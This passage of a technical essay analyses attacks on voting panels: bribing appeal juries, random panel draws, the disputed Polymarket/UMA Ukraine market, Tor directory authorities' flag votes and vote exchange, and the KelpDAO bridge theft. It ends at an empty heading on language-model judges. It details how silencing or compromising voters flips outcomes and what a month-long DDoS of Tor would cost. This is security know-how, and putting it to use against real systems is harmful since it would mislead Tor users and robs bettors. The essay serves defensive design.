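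Appeals can make the briber corrupt more than one vote. In the scheme that Buterin examined, each round of voting decides whom to reward for the round before it, with no last round. The attacker needs a fund large enough to cover every future round, but the fund can be finite because members care less about distant payments. It is roughly the payment for one round divided by the interest rate, or about 20 for a payment of 1 and interest of 5% per round. Members who expect the attacker to control some later round also have reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the rounds before it. Appeals to further rounds of the same voters therefore have much the same effect as a large deposit, but are more complex.

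### Drawing the panel at random

If members are drawn at random from a large pool after an item arrives, an attacker cannot know in advance whom to corrupt. If 20% of the pool is compromised and honest members never make mistakes, a panel of nine has a compromised majority in 1.96% of draws. But an attacker who can submit the same item 100 times, and face a new panel each time, has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

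| Panel size | Compromised majority in one draw | In at least one of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.96% | 86% |
| 21 | 0.097% | 9.2% |
| 41 | 0.0008% | 0.08% |

These figures assume that the pool is much larger than the panel. If the pool has only 45 members, nine of them compromised, each compromised member drawn noticeably reduces the chance of drawing another. The probability of a compromised majority on a panel of nine then falls to 0.91%.

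Honest mistakes make the attack far easier. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, model a pool in which a share *α* of members always oppose the decision that most honest members favour. If an honest member supports that decision with probability *p*, a randomly drawn member supports it with probability

(1 − α)p.

If 20% of members are compromised (*α*) and honest members are right 70% of the time (*p*), a randomly drawn member votes correctly 56% of the time. A panel of nine then makes the wrong decision in 35.5% of draws, compared with 9.9% when nobody is compromised. With two attempts, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong decision, provided that honest members' mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. Increasing the panel to 41 members reduces the error rate only to about 22%.

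If (1 − *α*)*p* is below one half, larger panels are more likely to reach the wrong decision. With 20% of the pool compromised, this happens when honest members vote for the right decision less than 62.5% of the time. Lago and colleagues therefore reject a single safe percentage of compromised members, because the safe level depends on how clear the item is, how large the panel is, what the attacker can do and how much risk is acceptable. Their calculations do not cover attackers who choose whom to corrupt after the panel is drawn.

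A panel can limit retries by keeping the same members for every resubmission of an item, although an attacker may be able to disguise the item. It can also charge a fee for each attempt. If each attempt has a 1.96% chance of success, an attacker needs about 51 attempts on average, so losing a fee of more than about 2% of the potential gain each time makes the attack unprofitable. At the 35.5% error rate, the fee would have to exceed 35.5% of the gain, which honest users might refuse to risk.

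Random selection also needs random numbers that the attacker cannot influence. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* includes a contract that pays participants to bias Ethereum's source of random numbers. A briber can also offer money to the whole pool in advance, so that whoever is drawn already has a reason to vote for B. Random selection therefore protects better against break-ins than against open offers of money.

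### The Ukraine market on Polymarket

In March 2025, a disputed vote on Polymarket showed how much influence a large voter can have without any known bribe. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, uses UMA to decide who has won. According to CoinDesk (2025), anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond of $750. If someone challenges it, holders of UMA's tokens vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* reports that people dispute about 1.5% of proposals.

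The disputed market took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. About $7 million had been traded on it. No agreement had been reached, but the probability implied by the price of a "yes" bet rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, CoinDesk reported. Someone had proposed "yes" as the result too early and someone else had challenged it, but the token holders voted for "yes", and the bets were paid out on that result.

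Many users blamed a single large token holder. CoinDesk's report *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identified an account, BornTooLate.eth, that held about 1.3 million tokens and had voted "yes". ForkLog relayed a claim by the journalist Colin Wu that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. The two figures may describe different sets of accounts. By either figure, "yes" needed many other votes to win.

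The reports also differ on whether the voter profited. Wu claimed the voter did, but CoinDesk found that the market's biggest winner made only about $55,000, while buying 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million. The account had been collecting tokens for over a year, so its owner probably did not buy them just for this vote. UMA's supporters denied that the vote was an attack and said the system had worked as intended. Polymarket said the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure".

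The case is therefore good evidence that a token vote can contradict the public facts, but weak evidence of a profitable attack. UMA is supposed to be secure because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than an attacker could gain. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, a majority was about 10 million, which would have cost at least $15 million at the price CoinDesk's figures imply. But a voter with 25% does not need to buy a majority if enough others vote the same way, whether because they agree or because UMA penalises voters on the losing side. The buyer can also reuse or resell the tokens, so the purchase price is not lost. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a few holders can influence results when voting power is concentrated or few people take part.

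Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, treat the Ukraine market as a security failure. In UMA's design, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so there is no independent check if someone gains control of the vote. A fall in the token's price might punish the attackers, but the size of that loss is unrelated to what they gained from a particular market, and it does not compensate the people who lost their bets.

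One proposal would keep the token vote for ordinary disputes but let anyone who posts a bond appeal to a separate, trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, those who voted for the false result lose their stakes, and the money compensates the people harmed by that result. To deter manipulation, the stakes behind the votes needed to control a decision must be at least as large as the possible gain. If a false result could earn $200,000 and half the votes are enough to control it, all voters together must stake at least $400,000.

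Members also need to be paid for checking the evidence, or too few will take part. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, Liu and colleagues found that 99% of the markets their system accepted needed rewards of at most about $120 under their baseline assumptions, and less than $500 when checking was expensive. The large stakes deter bribery only if the reviewer is honest and available. An attacker who can corrupt the reviewer can uphold a false result or take the stakes of members who voted correctly.

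## Silenced members and Tor's vote on relay flags (since 2006)

An attacker can change a panel's decision just by preventing some votes from arriving. Tor's designers noticed in 2006 that their voting rule had this weakness. Tor still uses the rule, and its code is public, so anyone can work out how many servers an attacker would have to silence.

### What Tor's directory authorities do

Tor usually sends a user's traffic through three relays. The first relay can see the user's address, and the last can see the destination. An attacker who runs both can try to match the traffic at the two ends, so users need a trustworthy list of relays. Servers called directory authorities produce that list, and the Tor Project's published tallies include nine of them.

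The Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3* describes three versions of the system. In the first, users' software trusted the most recent list signed by any one authority, so a single lying authority could mislead users about the whole network, and each additional authority made Tor less secure. In the second, the software collected statements from the authorities and accepted whatever more than half of them had stated. But users who downloaded these statements at different times could end up with different lists, and an unusual list sets a user apart from everyone else. In the third version, which Mathewson proposed in 2006, the authorities vote on a single list called the consensus.

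The authorities also vote on flags for each relay. The table lists the most important ones, with the conditions from the Tor Project's *Assigning flags in a vote* and *Vote and consensus status document formats*.

| Flag | Kind | When an authority votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Permission | It has connected to the relay within the last 45 minutes |
| Valid | Permission | The relay's software is not known to be broken, and the authority has not blacklisted the relay |
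| Guard | Permission | The relay is fast, stable and established enough to be a user's first relay |
| Exit | Permission | The relay lets traffic out to ordinary websites |
| BadExit | Warning | The relay should not be a user's last relay, for example because its internet provider censors traffic |
| MiddleOnly | Warning | The relay is unsuitable for any position except the middle |

The consensus leaves out any relay that lacks Running or Valid, so those two flags also determine which relays users can find.

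Honest authorities often disagree because each runs its own tests. For example, an authority votes to give a relay the Guard flag only if the relay's record of being online is at least as good as the median for established relays, and each authority calculates that median from its own observations. A relay near the cut-off can therefore pass at one authority and fail at another.

Each authority normally accepts no more than two relays at the same internet address, to make it harder for one operator to flood the network. In *It is no longer deterministic which Sybils we omit*, a developer writing as arma listed the votes on the Running flag for five relays at one address. The relays received zero, one, five, six and eight votes out of nine, so three got the flag. Eight of the nine authorities had voted for only two relays each, and the ninth was testing a limit of four. Because the authorities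 vote on each relay separately, they can approve a combination that most of them would reject.

### How the hourly vote works

Every hour, each authority signs a vote listing the relays it has on record and the flags it would give them, and sends this vote to the other authorities. At a set time, each authority requests any votes it has not received from the others. It then counts the votes, signs the result, called the consensus, and exchanges signatures with the others. Users' software accepts a consensus if more than half of the authorities it recognises have signed it.

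An attacker who blocks one connection between two authorities gains little, because the missing vote can arrive through a third authority. To silence an authority, the attacker has to keep its vote from all the others until they have counted the votes. A compromised authority could also send different votes to different authorities. *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* examines this attack.

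The authorities must all count the same votes. If one has a vote that the others lack, it may compute a different list, and the others can't use its signature on that list. The Tor Project's *dirvote.c*, the code that runs the vote, therefore rejects any vote that an authority sends after the others have begun asking for missing ones. In a Tor Project discussion of this change, its proposer acknowledged that an authority might still get its vote to only one other authority in time, and that the second might then become too slow to pass it on. In February 2020, nickm reported merging the change (*Idea to make consensus voting more resistant*, 2020).

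The change makes it less likely that a late vote will split the authorities and leave users without a new consensus. It also lets an attacker silence an authority by slowing it down, without having to knock it offline.

### Different majorities for different questions

The table applies the counting bases in the Tor Project's specification to nine authorities.

| Question | Requirement | Number needed |
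|---|---|---|
| Does the consensus list the relay? | More than half of all authorities list it | 5 |
| Does the relay get a flag? | More than half of the authorities that vote on the flag, and whose votes arrived, say yes | 1 to 5 |
| Which version of the counting procedure applies? | More than two thirds of the authorities whose votes arrived support it | 4 to 7 |
| Is the consensus valid? | More than half of all authorities sign it | 5 |

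Each vote lists the flags that the authority judges. If BadExit is on the list, the authority votes no on BadExit for every relay to which it does not give the flag. In the Tor Project's code, this applies even to relays that the vote does not mention. If BadExit is not on the list, the authority is not counted among the voters on BadExit, just as if an attacker had stopped its vote from arriving.

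For most numerical decisions, the authorities use the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. If the number of values is even, they take the lower of the two middle ones. The Tor Project's specification is inconsistent about network settings. One passage includes a setting if at least three authorities vote on it, while another requires votes from more than half of all authorities.

### The 2006 exchange

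Mathewson's proposal already contained the present rule for flags. In the bracketed note warning that this rule rewards attacks on dissenting authorities, he also asked whether the system could remember which flags each authority had set the last time its vote arrived.

Roger Dingledine, another of Tor's designers, replied with a variant that he called "plausible". Each authority would keep the last vote it had seen from each of the others. If an authority went missing and its last vote was no more than about a week old, the others would count it as voting no on every flag it had listed as one it judged.

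Under Mathewson's idea, a missing authority that last voted to give a relay the Guard flag would still count as a yes. Dingledine's idea would use the old vote only to keep the authority in the total number of voters, and would count the authority as a no.

Tor's current rules include neither idea. The Tor Project marks the proposal as implemented, but its specification does not provide for remembered votes. The code of a recent development version, 0.4.9.2, rejects votes from any round but the current one. Authorities keep the previous round's votes for a while so others can download them, but do not count them again.

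Tor may leave absent authorities out of the count partly because honest servers also fail. Mathewson's stated goals included not "degrading badly" when a few authorities were offline. Suppose six authorities vote yes on a flag and three vote no, and then two of the six break down. The relay keeps the flag by four votes to three under Tor's rule. If a flag always required five yes votes, the relay would lose it even though no authority had changed its vote.

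### Attaching a permission flag

The calculations below apply Tor's published rules to invented votes. They do not come from the Tor Project or describe known attacks.

Suppose all nine authorities vote on Guard. Three vote to give the flag to an attacker's relay, and six vote against. As in the earlier example of an official who removes voters, the attacker can win by silencing four of the six opponents or by compromising two. Compromising one and silencing two also works, because the relay then has four yes votes out of seven. In general, if the no votes exceed the yes votes by *m*, the attacker succeeds when

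2c + d > m,

provided that every compromised or silenced authority would otherwise have voted no. The same sum, 2*c* + *d*, appeared in the bound for honest members who all agree. When they disagree, an attacker only has to overcome the margin between the two sides. If all nine authorities stayed in the counting base, silencing would gain the attacker nothing.

The requirement for five signatures limits the attack but does not prevent it. If four authorities are silenced, the remaining five are just enough to sign. The two of them that oppose the relay still sign, because by signing, an authority confirms only that it counted the votes it had and got this result. If the attacker silences a fifth authority, there is no new consensus and the relay gains nothing.

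The rule for listing relays offers some protection. The consensus lists a relay only if five authorities list it, so when four are silent, all of the other five must do so. Either of the two remaining opponents could defeat the attack by leaving the relay out of its vote, rather than listing it without the Guard flag. But the rule also lets a single compromised authority remove any relay while four others are silent.

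Close votes are easier to change. If a relay has four votes for a flag and five against, an attacker can get it the flag by silencing two opponents. Removing a flag takes one fewer, because a tie counts against the flag. One of the relays arma listed had the Running flag by five votes to four. If an attacker silenced any one of its five supporters, the relay would have four votes out of eight and disappear from the consensus.

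An attacker should be able to tell easily which authorities to silence. Under Mathewson's proposal, each authority publishes its vote at a web address, so the attacker can read which ones opposed a relay an hour earlier. The attacker has to repeat the attack every hour to keep the relay's flag, because each new vote replaces the last.

### Removing a warning flag

An attacker usually wants to keep a warning flag off a relay. Suppose five of the nine authorities vote on BadExit, and four of them vote to attach it to the attacker's relay. If the attacker silences two of the four, the flag stays on by two votes to one. If the attacker silences three, the vote is tied one to one, and the flag comes off.

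Dingledine's variant, which counts silenced authorities as no votes, would make this attack easier. The flag would always need three yes votes out of five, so the attacker would need to silence two of its four supporters instead of three.

Counting a missing vote as a no fully prevents silencing from giving a relay the Guard flag. But it weakens BadExit, because a no vote on that flag clears the relay instead of restricting it. To be safe against false passes, a panel must count a missing vote as a no on permission flags such as Guard and as a yes on warning flags such as BadExit.

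A Tor Project monitoring notice records one such divided vote. Three authorities (gabelmoo, Faravahar and longclaw) voted to give a relay the BadExit flag, and a fourth, moria1, voted against. Under Tor's rule, an attacker would have needed to silence two of the three to remove the flag. If missing votes had counted as no, silencing one would have been enough.

### When few authorities vote on a flag

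The Tor Project's *Dir auths should vote about Invalid like they do about BadExit* describes a time when only three authorities voted on the BadExit flag. Any two could attach it to a relay, whereas removing the Valid flag required five of the nine authorities. The authorities' operators found the smaller number convenient because they could respond faster to misbehaving relays. According to the ticket, needing five votes was slowing the response to another kind of malicious relay, and it proposes a similar shortcut for Valid.

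This speed made the flag easier to abuse. An attacker who compromised two of the three authorities could have put BadExit on every exit relay. One who silenced all three could have removed every BadExit flag at once, and the remaining six authorities would still have been enough to sign the consensus. The same attack works against any warning flag that four or fewer of the nine authorities vote on.

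Tor has a safeguard against this for only one flag, Running. If none of the votes that arrive covers Running, the Tor Project's code does not produce a consensus, because a list without running relays would stop many users' software from working. The code still produces a consensus when none of the votes covers BadExit, but without any BadExit warnings.

One authority can also set a flag by itself if no other votes on it. This happened by accident on 5 May 2021, according to the Tor Project's bug report *dirauth* (2021). Developers had recently added a Sybil flag so that an authority could mark relays that exceeded the limit for one address. They intended the flag to appear only in individual votes. But maatuska was the only authority that listed Sybil among the flags it judged, so its yes vote was a majority of the votes on that flag, and Sybil appeared in the consensus.

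The mistake probably did little harm, since the relay kept its Running and Valid flags. But the code still makes the same comparison, so an attacker could cause the same situation deliberately. If five authorities vote on BadExit, an attacker who has compromised one of them and silences the other four controls the flag. The five authorities still running, including the compromised one, can still sign the consensus.

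Tor's developers considered a similar danger when they designed MiddleOnly. On a Tor Project mailing list, David Goulet objected to letting one authority set the flag regardless of what the others thought. Another contributor pointed out that someone who compromised that authority could restrict every relay in the network. Someone also replied that one authority was easy to compromise, and that police could do it with just a subpoena, while compromising a majority in different countries was much harder.

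MiddleOnly now follows the same rule as most other flags. When it passes, the counting procedure also removes Guard and Exit from the relay. An authority that votes for MiddleOnly is also supposed to vote against Guard and Exit, but this adds no protection against silencing, because silencing the authority removes the vote that contains both objections.

### Silencing the authorities that measure speed

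Users' software chooses fast relays more often, so an attacker can also gain by making a relay appear faster than it is. Some authorities measure relays' speeds, and the consensus uses the median measurement if at least three of them have measured the relay.

If seven authorities measure a relay at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the median is 40. An attacker who silences the three with the lowest figures raises the median to 50, the lower of the two remaining middle values. If the attacker instead compromises those three and has them report enormous speeds, the median rises to 70. An attacker who compromises four authorities can set the median to any value.

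The minimum of three measurements gives attackers another way to manipulate the consensus. If fewer than three arrive for a relay, the consensus uses figures based on what the relay reports about itself. The Tor Project's specification caps these figures, but only if at least three votes contain measurements of any relay. If six of the nine authorities measure speeds and an attacker silences four of those six, only two votes with measurements remain, so the consensus uses figures based on the relays' own reports, without a cap. At least seven authorities would have to measure speeds for three to remain after an attack on four.

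Some protection remains because each authority limits the self-reported speed in its own vote. According to the Tor Project, the limit is 10 megabytes per second. A slow relay could still exaggerate its speed up to that limit.

### Ways to treat a missing vote

The table shows how many authorities an attacker must silence under several rules in the two earlier examples. In the first, the attacker wants a permission flag that three authorities support and six oppose. In the second, the attacker wants to remove a warning flag that four support and one opposes.

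| Treatment of a missing vote | To gain the permission | To remove the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count (Tor's rule) | 4 | 3 |
| Counted as no | Impossible | 2 |
| Counted as yes | 2 | Impossible |
| Replaced by that authority's last vote | Impossible while old votes count | Impossible while old votes count |
| Left out, and the flag lapses if fewer than three authorities vote on it | 4 | 3 |

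Counting missing votes as no on permission flags and as yes on warning flags would stop both attacks, but it could also block good relays. If five authorities vote on BadExit and an attacker silences three of them, every exit relay would have three yes votes out of five, and users would have no exits left. Silencing five of the nine authorities would stop the consensus, so an attacker who wants a consensus can silence at most four. To prevent the loss of all exits, at least eight authorities would have to vote on BadExit, because four missing votes out of eight are not a majority.

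Mathewson's idea of counting a silenced authority's last vote looks best in the table because neither relay's record has changed. It works less well when a relay starts to misbehave. Suppose all nine authorities last voted to give a relay the Guard flag, and the attacker who runs it then silences four of them. Their four old yes votes still count, so all five remaining authorities must vote no to remove the flag. If one of them misses the problem, the relay keeps the flag with five votes out of nine. Under Tor's present rule, three no votes out of five would remove it.

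Remembered votes also create a risk of replay, in which an attacker presents an old signed vote as an authority's latest. Authorities now prevent this by rejecting votes from other rounds. If two authorities remembered different votes from a missing authority, they could also compute different lists. The consensus already includes a digital fingerprint of each vote used to compute it, so the authorities could perhaps agree to reuse only votes whose fingerprints appear in a recent consensus. Dingledine's variant would have less trouble with outdated verdicts, but the authorities would still need to agree on which flags the missing authority had judged.

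A later proposal, *Abstaining from votes on individual flags* (Mathewson, 2011), would let an authority vote yes, no or abstain on a flag for each relay. A relay would get the flag if it had more yes votes than no votes. A flag could appear in the consensus only if at least three authorities, or half of all authorities if that was fewer, voted on it at least occasionally. When a reader asked about this minimum in 2013, Mathewson explained that no single authority should be able to act as "a dictator for a flag".

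The proposed minimum would have kept the Sybil flag out of the consensus in 2021, but the Tor Project lists the proposal as "Reserve" and has not adopted it. Even with the minimum, one authority could still decide whether a particular relay gets a flag. If three authorities vote on a flag but two abstain on that relay, the third can assign the flag by one vote to none.

If a vote requires a minimum number of voters and too few take part, relays lose a privilege when the flag is a permission (the vote fails closed), but malicious relays lose their warning when the flag is a warning (it fails open). Suppose all four authorities that vote on BadExit agree that a relay is malicious. Under Tor's rule, an attacker has to silence all four to remove the flag. With a minimum of three voters, silencing two is enough, and it also removes the flag from every other flagged relay.

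A minimum of three would not protect Guard in the earlier example either, because five votes still arrive. The minimum would have to be six to stop that attack, and eight for a relay with four votes in favour and five against, because silencing two opponents leaves seven votes. But with a minimum of eight, an attacker who silenced any two authorities could take Guard away from every relay.

Tor already stops the whole vote when five of the nine votes are missing. The Tor Project's code does not try again within the same round, so the authorities wait for the next scheduled vote. They could instead require all nine votes to produce a consensus. Silencing an authority could then never change a flag, but anyone who silenced one could stop the list from being updated.

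Users would keep access for a while because, according to the Tor Project, their software keeps using the last consensus for up to 24 hours after it expires if it cannot find a newer one. This gives the operators time to restore the missing authorities, but it also preserves every flag in the old list. An attacker whose relay is about to lose its place can therefore delay the loss by silencing five authorities before the vote, without changing the result of any count.

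## Attacks on the exchange of votes (2025 and 2026)

Tor's nine authorities each count the votes themselves, so even a sound counting rule gives a single result only if they all hold the same votes. Tor's procedure allows an attacker to prevent this by sending different votes to different authorities or by delaying votes past the deadline for exchanging them.

### Four rounds of 150 seconds

Zhongtang Luo and three colleagues presented *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* at a security conference in 2024 and posted it online in 2025. The paper uses Tor's source code to reconstruct how the authorities exchange votes. They start ten minutes before each new consensus is due and work in four rounds of 150 seconds. They send their votes in the first round, request missing votes in the second, count the votes and sign the result in the third, and collect missing signatures in the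 fourth.

This schedule works only if messages arrive within 150 seconds. It also does not check whether all authorities received the same version of each vote, because in the second round an authority requests only the votes it is missing. Signatures alone do not solve this. In the generals' problem, signed orders expose a traitor only because the lieutenants show one another what he signed.

### How one authority can produce two valid lists

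Suppose eight honest authorities are split four to four on whether to list a relay, and the ninth is compromised. The ninth sends four of them a vote that includes the relay and sends the other four a vote that omits it. The first group counts five votes to four for listing the relay, and the second counts five to four against. Each group signs its own list, so each list has four signatures.

If the compromised authority signs neither list, Tor has no new consensus. If it openly signs the list without the relay, that list becomes the consensus. It can then secretly sign the other list, which produces a second document with five valid signatures. Users' software would accept either document.

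The attacker must still deliver the second list to a victim. When a user's software starts, it picks a source for the list at random, and that source may be the compromised authority. An attacker who can interfere with the user's connection could also substitute the list. The software later discards the list, so no evidence remains on the user's computer. The public archive would show only a consensus with some signatures missing, which can also happen when an authority is offline. The researchers therefore concluded that nobody can tell from the archive whether such an attack has happened.

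A single compromised authority can change an item on the list only if the honest authorities are evenly divided on it. An attacker can create such a split over new relays by revealing them to only some of the honest authorities. Volunteers who study the public list might notice a group of suspicious relays suddenly appearing, but they would never see the second list.

Preventing a consensus is easier than forging one. A compromised authority can send different recipients different speeds for the same relay, so that they calculate different medians and can't use one another's signatures.

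Requiring more signatures would stop some forgeries. Two valid lists need ten signatures in total, which is what eight honest authorities signing once and one compromised authority signing twice can supply. If each list needed six signatures, two lists would need 12, and two compromised authorities and seven honest ones could supply only 11. But four missing authorities, instead of five, could then stop the consensus, and a single authority could still stop it by splitting the others.

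### What the researchers demonstrated

The researchers tested a version of the attack on a private network with nine authorities, three of them compromised. The consensus uses measurements of a relay's speed if at least three authorities report them, so the compromised authorities could set the speed of a new relay that no other authority had measured. A very high speed would attract many users, but it would also stand out on the public list.

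The three compromised authorities sent votes with a false, very high speed to two honest authorities and ordinary votes to the other four. The two honest authorities signed a list containing the false speed. Signatures from the three compromised authorities would make that list valid, while the ordinary list could still have seven signatures and become the public consensus.

The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can get honest authorities to sign a malicious list, but it does not directly test whether one compromised authority is enough. That claim rests on the count of votes and signatures above, which is simple enough to be convincing but depends on the eight honest authorities being evenly split.

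### Detecting contradictory votes

Tor already had a public monitor that collected each authority's vote from the authority itself. A compromised authority could evade detection by giving the monitor the same version of its vote that it gave most other authorities. The researchers built an addition called TorEq, which collects all the votes each authority received and compares the copies.

With TorEq, the monitor took an average of 229 seconds to produce its hourly report, instead of 135, and downloaded 141 megabytes instead of 18. This overhead is small for an hourly check, but the check comes after the authorities have signed. A victim may already be using the malicious list, and Tor's operators have to deal with the problem by hand. The monitor is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who compromises it or knocks it offline can avoid detection.

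### A repair that makes authorities compare votes

To prevent the attack, the researchers designed a new exchange called DirCast. Each authority sends out its signed vote, and every recipient signs and forwards what it received. An authority provisionally accepts a vote if at least five authorities forwarded it and none forwarded a different version. In further rounds, the authorities pass on their evidence until they all accept the same vote or all record a blank. Two contradictory votes signed by the same authority also prove that it lied.

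DirCast works with up to four compromised authorities out of nine, as long as messages arrive on time. It could not help against five, because five authorities could sign any list without the others.

The researchers added about 1,000 lines to the 13,000 lines of Tor's directory code and ran the result on nine rented servers in Europe and the United States. With rounds shortened to 24 seconds, the current exchange took 96 seconds and DirCast took 120. When one authority sent contradictory votes, DirCast took 216 seconds. With Tor's normal 150-second rounds, DirCast would take 12.5 minutes without an attack and 22.5 minutes with one, so the authorities could still finish within the hour.

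These tests used at most 3,000 relays, less than half the number in Tor. The researchers reduced the extra traffic by sending only the entries that had changed since the last consensus, and estimated from their measurements that the method would also work with 10,000 relays. A later test on slower connections gave less favourable results.

### Why five minutes of delay is enough

An attacker can also exploit the time limits without compromising any authority. *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many machines flood a server with traffic so that it can't do its normal work. The authorities exchange their votes in the first two rounds, which together last 300 seconds. If five of the nine authorities can't deliver their votes in that time, each of the other four has only four of the five votes it needs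 to compute a consensus. The attempt then fails, even if all nine authorities are working normally a minute later.

To test this, Luo and colleagues restricted the connections of five authorities in a simulation, not on the real network. With 8,000 relays, each authority needed about 10 megabits per second to exchange votes in time. An earlier study had estimated that this kind of attack would leave a server only 0.5 megabits per second, and at that bandwidth the simulated authorities failed to produce a consensus.

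There is also evidence of such overloads on the real network. In an attack that Luo and colleagues date to January 2021, repeated requests for the consensus pushed an authority's traffic above 400 megabits per second and disrupted the production of new lists for several hours. Perry (2023), a Tor developer, wrote in *Tor's history of D/DoS attacks; strategy for mitigation* that the project had seen periodic attacks against the directory.

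### The $53.28 estimate

Luo and colleagues estimated that stopping every consensus for a month would cost $53.28. They assumed that each authority has a connection of 250 megabits per second and that an attacker must fill 240 of those. They took the price of hired attack traffic from a 2019 study, at $0.00074 per megabit per second for an hour. Flooding five authorities for five minutes then costs

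5 × 240 × (5/60) × $0.00074 = $0.074.

Repeating this every hour for 30 days gives $53.28.

Some of these assumptions may understate the attack's cost. The 250-megabit figure comes mainly from one post about an authority's connection, and traffic above 400 megabits in the earlier attack suggests that at least one authority can handle more. The authorities also use some defences whose effect is unknown. In the paper's test of an outage, Tor's software tried again after 30 minutes, and an attacker who also had to stop those retries would pay about twice as much. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the attack would cost about $530 a month, which many attackers could afford.

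How soon users would notice is less clear. Luo and colleagues describe a consensus as stale after one hour and unusable after three, so three failed hourly votes in a row would disable the network. But if users' software keeps using the expired consensus for the further 24 hours that Tor's specification allows, an attacker would have to stop 27 hourly votes in a row. At the paper's prices, that would raise the cost only from about 22 cents to about $2, but it would give the operators a day to respond.

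### A replacement that can wait

A longer time limit would not solve the problem, because the attacker could continue for longer. It would also give users older information about relays. The authorities cannot safely keep restarting the exchange until it succeeds either, because they might finish in different attempts and end up with different lists.

Luo and colleagues instead designed an exchange for partial synchrony, in which messages may be delayed for an unknown time before the network recovers. Each authority sends its vote to the others, then waits until it has all nine votes, or until a time limit has passed and it has at least seven. It then sends signed fingerprints of the votes it holds to the authority acting as leader.

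The leader proposes which votes to count. It includes a vote if at least three authorities hold the same version. At most two authorities may be compromised, so at least one of the three is honest and can supply a copy. To leave a vote out, the leader must show either two contradictory versions signed by the same authority or signed statements from three authorities that they did not receive it. The proposal must include at least seven votes. The authorities then agree on one proposal and count only the votes in it. If the first leader fails, a new one takes over.

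Only the first stage involves large files, so slow connections delay the process without making it fail. In simulations with connections of 0.5 megabits per second, the authorities produced a consensus in about 15 minutes. At 20 megabits per second with 9,000 relays, the new exchange took about five seconds longer than the current one. At 10 megabits per second, the current exchange failed with more than about 8,000 relays, and DirCast with more than about 2,000. DirCast's extra messages protect against lying authorities but make DirCast easier to stop by flooding.

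The researchers also simulated an attack that cut off five authorities completely for five minutes. The table compares the three designs.

| Exchange | Compromised authorities it tolerates | Time to a new consensus after the five-minute attack ends | Authorities that must stay offline to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | None, if honest votes are evenly split | 35 minutes | 5 |
| DirCast | 4 | 35 minutes | 5 |
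| Partial synchrony | 2 | About 10 seconds | 3 |

The new exchange recovers quickly, but it needs seven votes, so it can't produce a consensus while three authorities are offline. To keep blocking the consensus, an attacker would have to flood three authorities continuously, instead of flooding five for five minutes every hour. At the paper's prices, that would cost about $380 a month, which is roughly seven times as much but still affordable.

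It also doesn't fix the weakness in Tor's vote on flags. Luo and colleagues assume that the result will be sound if honest votes outnumber false ones, but an attacker could still reverse a close vote among honest authorities by delaying two of their votes. Requiring seven votes makes this less damaging than in the current exchange, which can go ahead with four votes missing. To prevent the attack entirely, Tor would have to change how it counts missing votes as well as how authorities exchange votes.

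### Tor's response

According to *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, Tor's security team acknowledged the report of contradictory votes in May 2022, nine days after receiving it, and met the researchers that summer. Tor added TorEq to its public monitor in August 2023 but did not adopt DirCast. The researchers explained that Tor was rewriting its software in another programming language, in a project called Arti, and was not actively developing the authorities' part of the old software.

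Luo and colleagues reported the denial-of-service attack on 30 December 2024 and suggested additional defences. They had received no direct reply when they wrote their paper. They cite a Tor document from about the same time that defers fixes for the remaining denial-of-service weaknesses to Arti, but they found neither code nor plans for a directory authority in Arti. Tor was therefore still using the four-round exchange in 2025, with the monitor to detect contradictory votes. Luo and colleagues expected the exchange to remain in use for the foreseeable future.

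### The KelpDAO theft

In April 2026, attackers used a similar combination of silenced and compromised servers to rob the bridge that let people move KelpDAO's digital token, rsETH, between blockchains. The bridge relied on LayerZero, a system in which servers called verifiers confirm that a transfer began on the other blockchain. An application can require several verifiers to agree, but KelpDAO's bridge used only one, run by the company behind LayerZero. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) puts the loss at 116,500 rsETH, or about $292 million.

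The verifier learned about transfers from a set of data servers. LayerZero says the attackers got into its systems on 6 March by deceiving a developer and later altered some of these servers (two, according to OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack*). Bitcoinist's *LayerZero Breaks Silence On $290M KelpDAO Crypto Exploit*, which quotes the company's first statement, reports that the attackers then flooded the unaltered servers with traffic, so the verifier switched to the altered ones. LayerZero similarly said in May that the attackers had flooded its outside data provider, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*.

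Silencing servers was useful because the verifier switched to whichever servers were still available. Suppose a verifier has five data servers, two of them compromised, and requires three matching answers. An attacker who silences the three honest servers can stop transfers but can't get a false one approved. If the verifier instead accepts answers from any servers that respond, the same attack gives the two compromised servers full control. Backup servers meant to keep the bridge working during an outage can therefore cause it to approve false transfers.

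LayerZero's monitoring did not detect the false data because the altered servers sent it only to the verifier and gave everyone else correct answers. Tor's old monitor had the same weakness, since it fetched each authority's vote from that authority. A check like TorEq, which compares what the recipients received, would have had a better chance of detecting the false data.

LayerZero at first blamed KelpDAO for using a single verifier, although OpenZeppelin notes that this was a common default. In May the company conceded that it should not have let its own verifier be the only check on high-value transfers, as The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports. It had also argued that several independent verifiers would have stopped the attack, which is true only if they use different data servers. If three verifiers had all switched to the same two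 altered servers, they would have approved the theft unanimously.

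## Panels of language-model judges (2024 to 2026)

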